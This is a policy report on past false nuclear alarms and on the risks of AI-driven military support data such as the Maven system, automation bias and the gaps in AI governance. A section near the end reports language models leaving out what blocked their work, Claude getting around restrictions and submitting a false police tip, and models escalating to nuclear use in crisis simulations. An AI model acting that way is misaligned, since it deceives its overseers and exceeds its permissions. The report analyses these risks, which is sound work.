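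Brown had already told Carter that new restrictions on connecting the test computer had eliminated the chance of a repeat. But *NORAD False Events* (1980), by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, records two more cases in which test data passed as real. On 5 March, a radar site's computer treated a simulated target as real. The next day, an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia received a wrong instruction and set a switch that sent out test data as a live warning. A general was monitoring both tests, staff recognised both errors at once, and no forces reacted.

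GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) reports that the part of the 427M that processed missile warnings also handled logistics, personnel and airfield data. Those functions did not cause the false alarm, but the arrangement shows that routine support software can share equipment with a nuclear warning system.

The US government also had trouble explaining the alarm. According to the State Department's *National Security Policy*, a volume of official records, Carter wrote on Brown's memo that he should have heard about the mistake immediately. Brzezinski's deputy called the memo an "unbelievable fuzzy-ball" from which nobody could work out what had happened. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, thought the message was the start of a propaganda campaign and recommended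 a sharp reply. The State Department's Soviet expert, Marshall Shulman, thought the United States could hardly blame Moscow for worrying.

The US took almost three weeks to reply to Brezhnev's message, then called it "inaccurate and unacceptable". US diplomats also wrongly told NATO allies that the fighters had taken off because of an earlier alert. These exchanges damaged trust but caused no crisis. During a confrontation, the same delay and wrong explanation could have done more harm.

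### A 46-cent chip

The next alarms came from a feature meant to make the system safer. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In May 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some zeros with twos.

The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) contains Defense Secretary Harold Brown's account to President Carter of false warnings that year. On 28 May, a screen at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody acted. On 3 June, at about 2:26 a.m., it showed two submarine-launched missiles, then 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had detected none, but within two minutes SAC still ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. Six minutes after the first false reading, SAC's screen showed 2,020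 land-based missiles. Six minutes after that, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, followed by 220 land-based ones that had apparently already landed.

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), found that in June all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and the screens differed from one another. In November the screens had matched, which made a false attack look real.

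NORAD's own screen got its data by another route and never showed the false numbers, so its denial was reliable but it could not see what it was sending to everyone else.

SAC's alert lasted about half an hour, much longer than the officers were unsure whether there was an attack. The Pentagon had called a formal conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But this also started the launch routine for the Pacific Command's airborne command post, which took off after NORAD had already confirmed there was no attack.

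On 6 June, NORAD ran the same equipment to find the fault. New software meant to stop false messages failed, and SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles. SAC crews started their engines again, and the alert lasted 17 minutes.

Investigators blamed the chip, but Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not make it fail again. GAO also blamed insufficient checks on outgoing warnings. NORAD added such checks, installed a screen that showed what it was sending, and changed the line-check message so it no longer resembled an attack warning. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should check NORAD's data against the sensors before alerting crews. GAO told Congress in 1985 that false events were still occurring.

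### Fifty missiles missing from the screens

On 23 October 2010, launch crews at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles, about a ninth of the country's land-based nuclear missiles. The outage lasted less than an hour. The Air Force traced it to an improperly installed circuit card in an underground computer. It said the missiles had remained secure and that it could still have launched them from an aircraft.

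Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later pointed out that the crews could not have carried out a launch order or known whether an enemy was trying to launch the missiles. The crews had lost contact with the missiles, rather than with warning radars as SAC had in 1961. But the United States was not in a major confrontation with a nuclear rival in October 2010, and it is not known to have raised its alert level.

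### Fuzes in Taiwan and a missile in Pakistan

A shipping error can also send the wrong equipment to a politically sensitive place. In 2006 the United States sent Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, four fuze assemblies from the nose cones of Minuteman missiles. Taiwan had ordered helicopter batteries. The assemblies contained no nuclear material, but they help set off a nuclear warhead.

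The Air Force had moved the assemblies in 2005 from a missile base to a warehouse in Utah, where staff stored them among unclassified supplies. Repeated inventories there did not reveal that they were missing. Taiwan reported receiving the wrong items, but for months Taiwanese and American officials treated this as an ordinary problem with an order. American officials recognised the parts and disclosed the error in March 2008. China protested and demanded an explanation, and President George W. Bush told China's president, Hu Jintao, that the shipment had been a mistake. Neither China nor the United States is known to have changed its force posture.

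The correction took well over a year because nobody thought it urgent to open the crates. If Chinese intelligence had discovered the shipment first, during a crisis over Taiwan, the United States would have had to explain how it had unknowingly sent nuclear weapon parts there.

The Indian case was more dangerous because a missile crossed a border between two nuclear-armed states. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that flew about 124 kilometres into Pakistan, damaging property but killing nobody. The whole flight lasted about seven minutes. Pakistan announced the incident the next day. India did not acknowledge it until 11 March, when it blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance.

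That August, India's air force announced that an inquiry had instead found human error. Three officers had not followed standard procedures, and the government dismissed them. Pakistan rejected this explanation as inadequate and called for a joint investigation.

Pakistan had tracked the Indian missile in flight. Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, reported that Pakistan prepared to strike India with a similar missile but held back because something about the launch seemed wrong. If so, Pakistan held back before India had explained anything. India's delay left Pakistan to work out for itself what had happened, and India's first explanation, which cited routine maintenance, turned out to be wrong or at least badly incomplete. A rival that has been given that explanation once may be slower to believe it next time, even when it is true.

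### What stopped them

The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983, six weeks before Able Archer, was the fault of the warning sensor itself, unlike the American alarms. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes how the Soviet Union's new warning satellites reported one American missile, then four more, because sunlight reflecting off high clouds resembled missile exhaust.

The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles, and he distrusted the new system. Soviet ground radars detected nothing, but real missiles would not yet have come into their view. Petrov therefore had very little evidence for his judgement, and the radars could only confirm it some minutes later.

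| Case | What ended the uncertainty | How long it took | Most serious military step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 loss of contact | Communications returned | About 4 minutes | Bombers moved to runways |
| November 1979 test data | Other sensors detected no missiles | 6–8 minutes | Fighters and a command post took off |
| 3 June 1980 chip failure | A telephone call, silent sensors and implausible numbers | Minutes, though the alert lasted about half an hour | Bomber crews started engines |
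| 1983 satellite alarm | An officer's doubt, later supported by radar | Minutes | None known |
| 2006 Taiwan shipment | Officials identified the parts | Well over a year | None known |
| 2010 loss of contact | Communications returned | Less than an hour | No known change in alert |
| 2022 Indian missile | Pakistan's restraint, then India's admission | 2 days for the admission | Pakistan reportedly prepared a missile |

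In 1979 and 1980, officers could compare the computer's output with data from the satellites and radars that fed it. The same check would not have helped Petrov, because his satellite data was wrong. Hart and Goldwater explain that American designers planned for such failures by combining satellites that detect a missile's heat with radars that track the missile itself, because the same false signal is unlikely to affect both.

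In the hypothetical aircraft fleet, someone could catch a faulty forecast by checking the raw vibration readings. If a new lubricant had altered the readings themselves, a mechanic would have to open the engine to find the error. A second headquarters looking at the same fleet display would not catch it in either case.

A false alarm also seems more convincing when relations between the rivals are tense. Suppose a screen is 10,000 times as likely to show a mass attack when one is under way as when none is. If officers had put the chance of an attack at one in a million, seeing the screen would raise it to about 1 per cent. If a severe crisis had already raised the chance to one in 1,000, it would rise to about 91 per cent. Officers who rightly dismissed a warning in peacetime might reasonably take the same warning seriously in a crisis, so their good record in calm years does not show how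 they would act then.

In 1980 reporters also asked the Pentagon whether Soviet warning officers might notice an American alert and start one of their own. An official would not rule it out, and said he hoped the Soviet Union had safeguards like America's. A telephone call between SAC and NORAD could settle an American officer's doubts, but it would not reassure a Soviet officer who saw American bombers starting their engines.

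### Whether organisations can prevent such accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that two features of a system make serious accidents hard to avoid. The first is complexity, which means that parts affect one another in ways nobody planned. The second is tight coupling, which means that one event quickly leads to the next, with little time or slack to intervene. The political scientist Scott Sagan applied this theory to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He added that military organisations are often slow to learn from mistakes because officials want to protect their careers and their institution's reputation.

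Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin were more optimistic. They studied organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which do dangerous work with few serious accidents. They attributed this safety record to leaders who put safety first, backup people and equipment, constant training, and junior staff with the authority to act when they notice a problem. La Porte objected that Sagan had exaggerated the disagreement. La Porte's group had tried to explain how some organisations perform well, and had never claimed that any organisation could prevent all accidents.

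The main dispute is whether backups and learning reduce danger faster than complexity adds to it. Several of the failures support Sagan, who doubts that they do. In 1961 the backup lines shared a weak point and gave officers false confidence. In June 1980 a safety check produced false warnings, and the attempt to diagnose the fault then caused another alert.

The official response also fits his account of how organisations protect themselves. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he complained that officials blamed cheap chips or individual mistakes instead of the system's design. GAO found that NORAD's superiors had overruled its objections to some of the standard military computers it had to use. Because the machines were inadequate, NORAD had to postpone 49 requirements for its warning system. GAO noted that the Air Force accepted the deficient system in September 1979,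 two months before the test-data alarm.

The same incidents also support the optimists. Trained officers quickly found independent evidence that the warnings were false. Fighters had taken off in November 1979, but none did in June 1980, and NORAD and SAC changed their equipment and instructions afterwards. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked in June because people had corrected the machine's errors, and they denied that the United States had come close to nuclear war. GAO, however, wrote that NORAD's false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis".

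Sagan seems right that organisations cannot reliably prevent false warnings, while La Porte and his colleagues help explain why staff stopped these so early. But stopping an error at headquarters in peacetime is easier than stopping it after a rival has reacted. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the same crews could have recognised a real attack if stray data had come first. Brown also worried that repeated false alarms might lead officers to ignore a true one.

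Most logistics systems are less tightly coupled than missile warning. A wrong shipment may take days to arrive, which gives somebody time to recall it. But the Taiwan case shows that the extra time helps only if somebody looks for the error. Software that sends new orders to depots, airfields and workshops within the same hour would remove much of that time.

### Why near misses cannot give the odds of war

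Hart and Goldwater counted the conferences that the command posts held about warning data from January 1979 to June 1980. The posts held 3,703 routine conferences, another 147 about possible threats to North America, and only four threat assessment conferences, which brought in more senior officers. They never reached the final stage, which would have included the president. GAO counted the 6 June alarm as a fifth threat assessment conference, although the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) placed it below that level.

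None of these events led to war, but that record sets only a loose limit on the risk. If each of n events had the same independent chance p of causing a war, the chance that none would do so is (1 − p)^n. A common way to set an upper limit is to find the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Events counted as near misses | Number | Upper limit on the chance of war per event |
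|---|---|---|
| Routine and possible-threat conferences | 3,850 | 0.08% |
| Possible-threat conferences only | 147 | 2% |
| Threat assessment conferences | 4 | 53% |

The broad definition makes each event look much safer, but it doesn't show that the world was safer. Multiplying each limit by the number of events a year gives upper limits of about two wars a year for the first two and about 1.4 for the last. Eighteen months is too short a period to tell us much about the risk of a rare disaster.

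A longer record narrows the estimate only a little. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have both had nuclear weapons since 1949. If the annual risk of nuclear war has been constant, 77 years without one imply an upper limit of about 4 per cent. A risk of 0.01 per cent a year would also fit the record. Learning about more near misses would not narrow this range unless researchers also knew how close each had come to war.

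The evidence also suffers from selection bias, because people can only study the past of a world in which they survived. Suppose each serious alarm has a 1 per cent chance of causing a nuclear war in one world and a 20 per cent chance in another. After ten alarms, the first world has a 90 per cent chance of having avoided war, and the second has an 11 per cent chance. If a war would have killed all the historians, any historian looking back on ten alarms in either world would find that none had led to war, so this record is weaker evidence for the safer world than these odds suggest.

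Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow" in 2010. Philosophers disagree about how much survivors should correct for it. The correction for a nuclear war is probably only partial, since some people would survive to study it. The effect hardly applies to a limited conventional war between India and Pakistan, because many historians would survive to study that.

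Secrecy also distorts the record. The 28 May 1980 alarm became public only in 2012. NORAD kept no records of false data caused by equipment failures before June 1980, although its spokesmen guessed that such failures happened two or three times a year. Governments may still be hiding worse cases, or may have released the ones in which their officers performed well. Journalists and historians pay more attention to the alarms that sound most frightening.

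The known cases can still show how often particular safeguards failed. The faulty chip put false missiles on SAC's screen in three incidents, and in two of them crews started their engines. NORAD's first software fix failed the only time it was needed. These samples are small too, but they consist of events that people observed, and an armed force could collect many more observations in exercises.

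## How commanders receive support data and whether they question it

In November 1979, officers who doubted what their screens showed could check with the people watching the satellites and radars. A commander who doubts a count of working trucks also needs something to check it against. Whether the commander has that depends on how the count reached headquarters. In the US military, such figures increasingly arrive through one piece of software.

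### How Maven came to carry support data

The Maven Smart System grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017 to bring AI to combat forces. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how the software, built by Palantir, shows intelligence, maps and the positions of friendly forces on one screen, where a user can also choose a target and order a strike.

James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it had by then replaced "six, eight, ten" other data analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). He listed logistics, supply chains, force readiness and budgeting among its newer uses (Edwards,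 2026, *Cameron Stanley*).

Much less is public about which maintenance and supply records Maven contains. The version used by US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and has added more since, but there is no public list of them. The support side also seems to lag behind the targeting side. Stanley credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, but Harper quotes him as saying in the same talk, "What we're not good at is understanding the entire data architecture", by which he meant connecting military logistics to purchasing and suppliers. He had also said that the war exposed a need for a better view of munitions stocks.

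The Marine Corps offers the clearest example of support data in Maven. Its units used to write situation reports in prose, and each headquarters combined the reports from below by hand before passing them up. *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool* (Terrill, 2026) reports that since 7 July 2026 all units have had to use the Operational Data Integration Nexus (ODIN), an application inside Maven. The F-35's logistics system, also called ODIN, is unrelated. Marines enter separate data points, the application takes some entries directly from official databases, and AI combines data on personnel, equipment readiness and supplies on one dashboard. *U.S. Marine Corps Announces Full Transition to ODIN Reporting System* (Seapower, 2026) calls it the Corps' future "single source of truth".

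Access to Maven is spreading quickly in the Marine Corps. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that about 5,500 Marines used it in a single month last summer, and that the Corps opened it to every command, including the reserves, on 1 October. *Air Force awards $100M production deal for AI-enabled readiness platform* (DefenseScoop, 2026) describes a similar change outside Maven, a plan to merge the Air Force's separate systems for aircrew scheduling, training and readiness.

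Automatic reporting should remove some errors, because nobody has to retype the figures and officers have fewer chances to make them look better on the way up. But an officer who combined reports by hand could notice that a battalion's figure looked odd and call to ask about it.

Replacing several systems with one has a similar drawback, because staff can no longer notice when two systems show different data. They lose little if the old systems all copied the same maintenance database, since a match between them was little evidence that the data was correct, as with the matching screens in 1979.

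A single system could improve checking by freeing analysts' time. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led the Maven project, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If they used even a tenth of the time saved to question doubtful figures, they would probably catch more errors than before. There seems to be no published evidence on whether they do.

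### What a summary leaves out

A figure that was correct when entered can mislead a commander who reads it later. Suppose three battalions have 100 trucks each, and each last reported 90 working. Two per cent of the working trucks break down each day and, for simplicity, nobody repairs them.

| Battalion's last count | Recorded as working | Probably working now |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 90 | 90 |
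| 5 days ago | 90 | 81 |
| 20 days ago | 90 | 60 |
| Total | 270 | 231 |

The dashboard shows that 90 per cent of the trucks work, but about 77 per cent do. A display that refreshes every minute can hide the problem, because it looks current even when the count is three weeks old.

A summary can also drop the uncertainty in a forecast. Suppose the software expects 80 trucks to be available next week, an operation needs 75, and the summary says only "80 trucks available". If the forecast has a standard deviation of 2 trucks, the chance of falling short is less than 1 per cent, but if the standard deviation is 10, the chance is about 31 per cent. A commander who reads only the summary can't tell which is the case.

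A summary can hide where a figure came from. If the software calculated the supply forecast and the readiness grade from the maintenance count, an error in that count could make all three indicate a shortage.

A database can attach a time, a range and an origin to every entry, so it can preserve these details better than prose. They help the commander only if the display shows them, and the published accounts of the Marine Corps dashboard mention none of the three. But in prose an officer can include a judgment that a form may have no field for, such as that the trucks run but would not survive a long march.

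Language models add another layer of summary. Maven has tools for analysing uploaded documents and building assistants that answer questions. An officer could ask which battalions can move tomorrow and get a fluent answer in seconds. SIPRI warns that people may overestimate what a system can do because they can talk to it in ordinary language, and that an opaque system may leave out context without the reader knowing.

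The model behind such a tool can also change. Anthropic's Claude had powered Maven's language features, but the Pentagon ordered its removal after a dispute over how the military could use it. CSIS could not say which model would replace it. A new model may keep different details in its summaries, so tests of the old one would not reliably show what the new one leaves out.

### How often people follow bad advice

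*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports one of the largest experiments on automation bias in a military setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. After five practice rounds, each participant saw ten aircraft for seven or ten seconds each, with some features hidden, and decided whether they were friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave a recommendation, which was randomly right or wrong, and the participant could change their answer.

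People with moderate knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers most often after AI advice. Their estimated rate was 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least knowledge and experience and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But changing an answer was sometimes the right choice, so these rates measure reliance on AI rather than error.

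In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful participant could verify the answer from the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for civilians.

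Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, the estimates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians. Military education may explain the gap, but we cannot tell from this study, because cadets differ from other students in many ways and took the test three years later.

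The cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of cases) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6 per cent). The civilians hardly distinguished between the two. If trained officers use such information, omitting it from a dashboard deprives them of something they would have acted on.

An aircraft in a picture is easier to check than a readiness figure. The researchers left the hardest rounds out of their error rates because a key feature was completely hidden and participants could not verify the advice. A general reading a truck count from 500 kilometres away is in much the same position as those participants, so the 8 per cent rate may be too optimistic for readiness data. The experiment also did not test whether people overlook a problem when the system raises no alarm, which is the more relevant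 mistake when maintenance software misses a fault.

Reliable software may make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Commanders would then be least likely to question a maintenance forecast that had been right for five years, even if a faulty update had just made it wrong.

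### When people trust a system too little

Rejecting correct information can be just as harmful as accepting wrong information. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent, far more often than either group followed wrong advice.

These figures probably overstate the distrust. According to the paper, they count only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the count for the cadets is 516 trials, close to the roughly 519 expected if it included every easier round with AI advice (236 cadets, five rounds each, AI advice in 44 per cent of them). Many of the trials counted as rejections may therefore be ones in which the AI agreed with the cadet, who had no reason to change the answer. The researchers also caution that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because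 they distrust the AI.

Real accidents are better evidence that crews both reject correct data and rely on faulty data. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's combat system had correct information about the aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own wrong judgement instead. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn note that the crews' established practice was to leave the system on its automated settings.

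Support systems can lose their users' trust if they raise too many false alarms, as ALIS, the F-35's logistics system, did with maintainers. A commander at headquarters whose dashboard had wrongly shown a fuel shortage four times might likewise ignore a fifth, accurate report and send out a brigade short of fuel.

### What current models do when they write reports or act

Language models can now both write and summarise the reports. OpenAI (2026) found in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

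Missing data would be easy to overlook in a readiness report. Suppose a model has to summarise equipment reports from 12 companies but can open only ten of them. If it writes that 90 per cent of vehicles work, that may be true of the ten companies, but a reader would have no reason to suspect that two were left out.

OpenAI did not test readiness reports, so its results cannot be used to estimate an error rate for them. The results show that a model can improve in other respects while becoming worse at disclosing gaps, so an armed force would need to test for this separately after each update. It is encouraging that the added instructions worked, but a military tool would have to include similar ones. An ordinary program could also count the files and withhold the total unless all 12 were present.

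The risk changes when a model can enter data or send messages. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July one of the company's smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic took about two months to find and report it. The company called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

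The tip did little harm because it was marked as spam. The delay is more relevant to support data. If an agent entered 50 non-existent engines in a supply database and nobody noticed for two months, planners could base many decisions on them. An agent that could not get a shipment approved might also find another form that did not require approval.

No evidence suggests that a model has done either of these things in a military system. Military networks may also give models far fewer permissions than Anthropic's tests did. A model with read-only access can describe records badly but can't change them. If a model can enter data, a human check like the supervisors' review in the Army's AIAM pilot should stop some false entries. It will stop fewer if the supervisor has 200 entries to approve and knows that the last 2,000 were fine.

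### Crisis simulations with language models

Other research tests how language models behave when they make the decisions themselves. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight countries interacting over 14 days. In each run, one model controlled every country, and each country could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in scenarios that began peacefully, after an invasion or after a cyberattack. All five showed some escalation that was hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

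Those models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now well out of date. The experiment also had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have behaved better.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the peaceful version with a small model, Mistral-7B, to see whether simple changes would reduce escalation. One change lowered the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and the others added short instructions to the prompt. They ran each version ten times.

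| Version | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.0, original prompt | 6.37 | none |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The de-escalation instruction also eliminated nuclear attacks. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that prompts and settings matter a great deal, so a user can also use them to make a model more aggressive. Even with the best changes, scores rose during the game. The study covered only one small model and did not measure whether the countries still achieved their goals.

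In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), Drinkall ran 90 crisis simulations to measure which targets GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 chose. All three attacked civilian targets, but Llama averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The models also accepted more civilian harm as the crises went on. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 per cent of them.

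No published simulation appears to have given the models false supply or readiness figures to see how their decisions changed. Rivera and colleagues tracked each country's military capacity, but they mainly compared results across models and opening scenarios. Drinkall's measures concern targeting.

A commander can see a model's choice to attack as a recommendation and reject it, but a model's report that 62 per cent of a brigade is ready looks like a fact. That figure changes which choices seem sensible before anyone recommends anything. If the underlying records were wrong, lowering the model's sampling temperature would not help, because the model would repeat the wrong figure more consistently.

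A more relevant experiment would put officers through the same crisis with different readiness figures. One group might see a true figure of 80 per cent and another a false figure of 50 per cent, and only some officers in each group would see the age and source of the data. Researchers could then measure how many officers asked for the figure to be checked, and how many moved forces before they got an answer.

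### Who would catch a wrong figure

A common reply to these concerns is that a wrong figure must get past many people, starting with staff officers, before it affects a crisis. There is some reason for confidence in these officers, since cadets usually resisted wrong advice and Pentagon staff officers have long discounted inflated reports from humans.

Having several reviewers protects against an error only if they can check different things. Suppose each of three officers has an 8 per cent chance of accepting a wrong figure, the same rate as the cadets. If their judgements were independent, all three would accept it about once in 2,000 times. But if the second and third officers see only the same dashboard as the first, the chance stays much closer to 8 per cent. According to SIPRI, even people who fully understand a system may be unable to assess its output when time is short or the data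 are complex.

Competing reports are a better safeguard when they come from different observations. Fuel use, a telephone call to the battalion or a visit to the motor pool could all expose a false count of working trucks. SIPRI recommends training operators to cross-check information from several sources and systems. Replacing many systems with one may remove this independent evidence along with the duplicates. An armed force could avoid that by keeping a few separate sources, even if they were slower and less convenient.

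Political leaders are well placed to question what a readiness figure means for a decision about war. They can ask whether a rival is likely to attack and whether there is time to wait for an inspection, but they would struggle to notice an error in the figure itself. In 1979 Brzezinski learned that a missile warning was false only because an assistant called to tell him.

The number of people who must approve a nuclear launch also varies by country. SIPRI notes that one leader can decide alone in the United States, Russia and France, while China may require agreement from a group. More people can object when a group decides, although they may all have read the same briefing.

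These leaders could stop a government from going to war over a false readiness figure. They are much less likely to stop a needless shipment that alarms a rival, because a logistics officer can order 1,000 tonnes of ammunition to a border depot without asking the president, who may not hear of it until the neighbouring government complains.

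## Which rules and safeguards cover support systems

The main rules on military AI leave a gap for planning software that sends ammunition to a border. The strictest US rule applies only to weapons, and the European Union's AI law excludes military use. Several international texts are broad enough to cover supply software, but they leave each government to check its own compliance.

### Whether the main rules cover a maintenance model

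The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three to approve them again before fielding. The services must test these weapons under realistic conditions and watch for changes in the design or operating environment that require new tests. The same requirements would suit a maintenance model trained on peacetime data, but the directive excludes "systems that are not weapon systems".

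The directive also reproduces the five ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted for its AI in 2020. Under these principles, data sources should be auditable and systems should be tested throughout their lives. A system that forecasts demand for parts should also meet them, but the directive does not require a senior official to approve it.

In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. That deadline passed in early September, and no new version appears to be public. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include the software that selects targets, but even that wider definition would not cover software that forecasts gearbox failures.

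The 2023 *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* has a much wider scope. In a commentary on it, Steene and Jenks (2023), two US defence officials, explain that "military AI capabilities" include decision-support systems and even payroll and recruitment software, so a maintenance model is clearly covered. The endorsing states agree to train users to resist automation bias, keep data sources auditable, and be able to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways.

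The declaration is not legally binding, however. Steene and Jenks also note that how rigorously a system is tested should depend on how much harm its failure could do. A government that considers parts forecasts low-risk could therefore test them lightly and still comply. Only a state's own defence personnel need to be able to audit its systems, so other states gain no right to inspect them.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague, Seoul and then A Coruña, Spain, have produced similar commitments. The outcome document of the 2026 A Coruña summit recognises risks "across various facets of the military domain" (REAIM, 2026), a phrase broad enough to include logistics. Spain's foreign ministry lists 45 states as endorsing REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), including France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom but not the United States, China or Russia.

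United Nations General Assembly resolutions are also broad and non-binding. The UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024) affirms that international law applies throughout the life of military AI. That matters a great deal for targeting, but international law barely addresses supply errors, such as an army ordering too many gearboxes.

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a follow-up resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations. Russia and the United States voted against it. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States had supported a similar text a year earlier but now feared a step towards global governance of the technology. The resolution led to a three-day meeting in Geneva in June 2026, which *UN Members Discuss AI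 in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes as the first of its kind under UN auspices. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, was asked to write a factual summary but not to inspect any software.

The EU's AI Act is legally binding and enforceable through fines, but Article 2(3) excludes AI that is exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same forecasting tool to airlines and air forces, the Act can apply to the product, but it does not restrict how an air force uses the tool. The Act's strictest duties apply to listed high-risk uses, which do not obviously include predicting when a truck will break down.

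| Rule | Does it cover a maintenance or logistics model? | Is it binding? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | No | Yes, within the Pentagon | Pentagon officials |
| 2023 Political Declaration | Yes | No | Each state checks itself |
| REAIM 2026 declaration | Probably | No | Each state checks itself |
| UN resolutions | Yes, in general terms | No | No inspector |
| EU AI Act | Only if the product also has a civilian use | Yes | Civilian regulators |

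### The American push for speed in 2026

On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, issued its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which covers office work and logistics as well as combat. The strategy directs the department's AI office to make the latest commercial models available to users within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models.

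The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The strategy lists test and evaluation, contracting and security approvals as possible "blockers". According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said such barriers were "now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

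Congress could remove the board's power over a safeguard by writing it into law. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026), but its approval does not make them law.

Trump's June order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), binds federal agencies and covers support software as well as weapons. It requires agencies to adopt AI faster, but also to ensure that all of it is reliable and robust. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", so a maintenance model that works only in peacetime would not qualify.

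NSPM-11 gave officials 90 days to issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems and 120 days to submit standard testing methods. It also requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This should make it harder for a vendor to replace the model behind a readiness summary unnoticed. The memorandum also defines a term for the response to AI malfunctions and lost data, but the rest of the public text never uses it.

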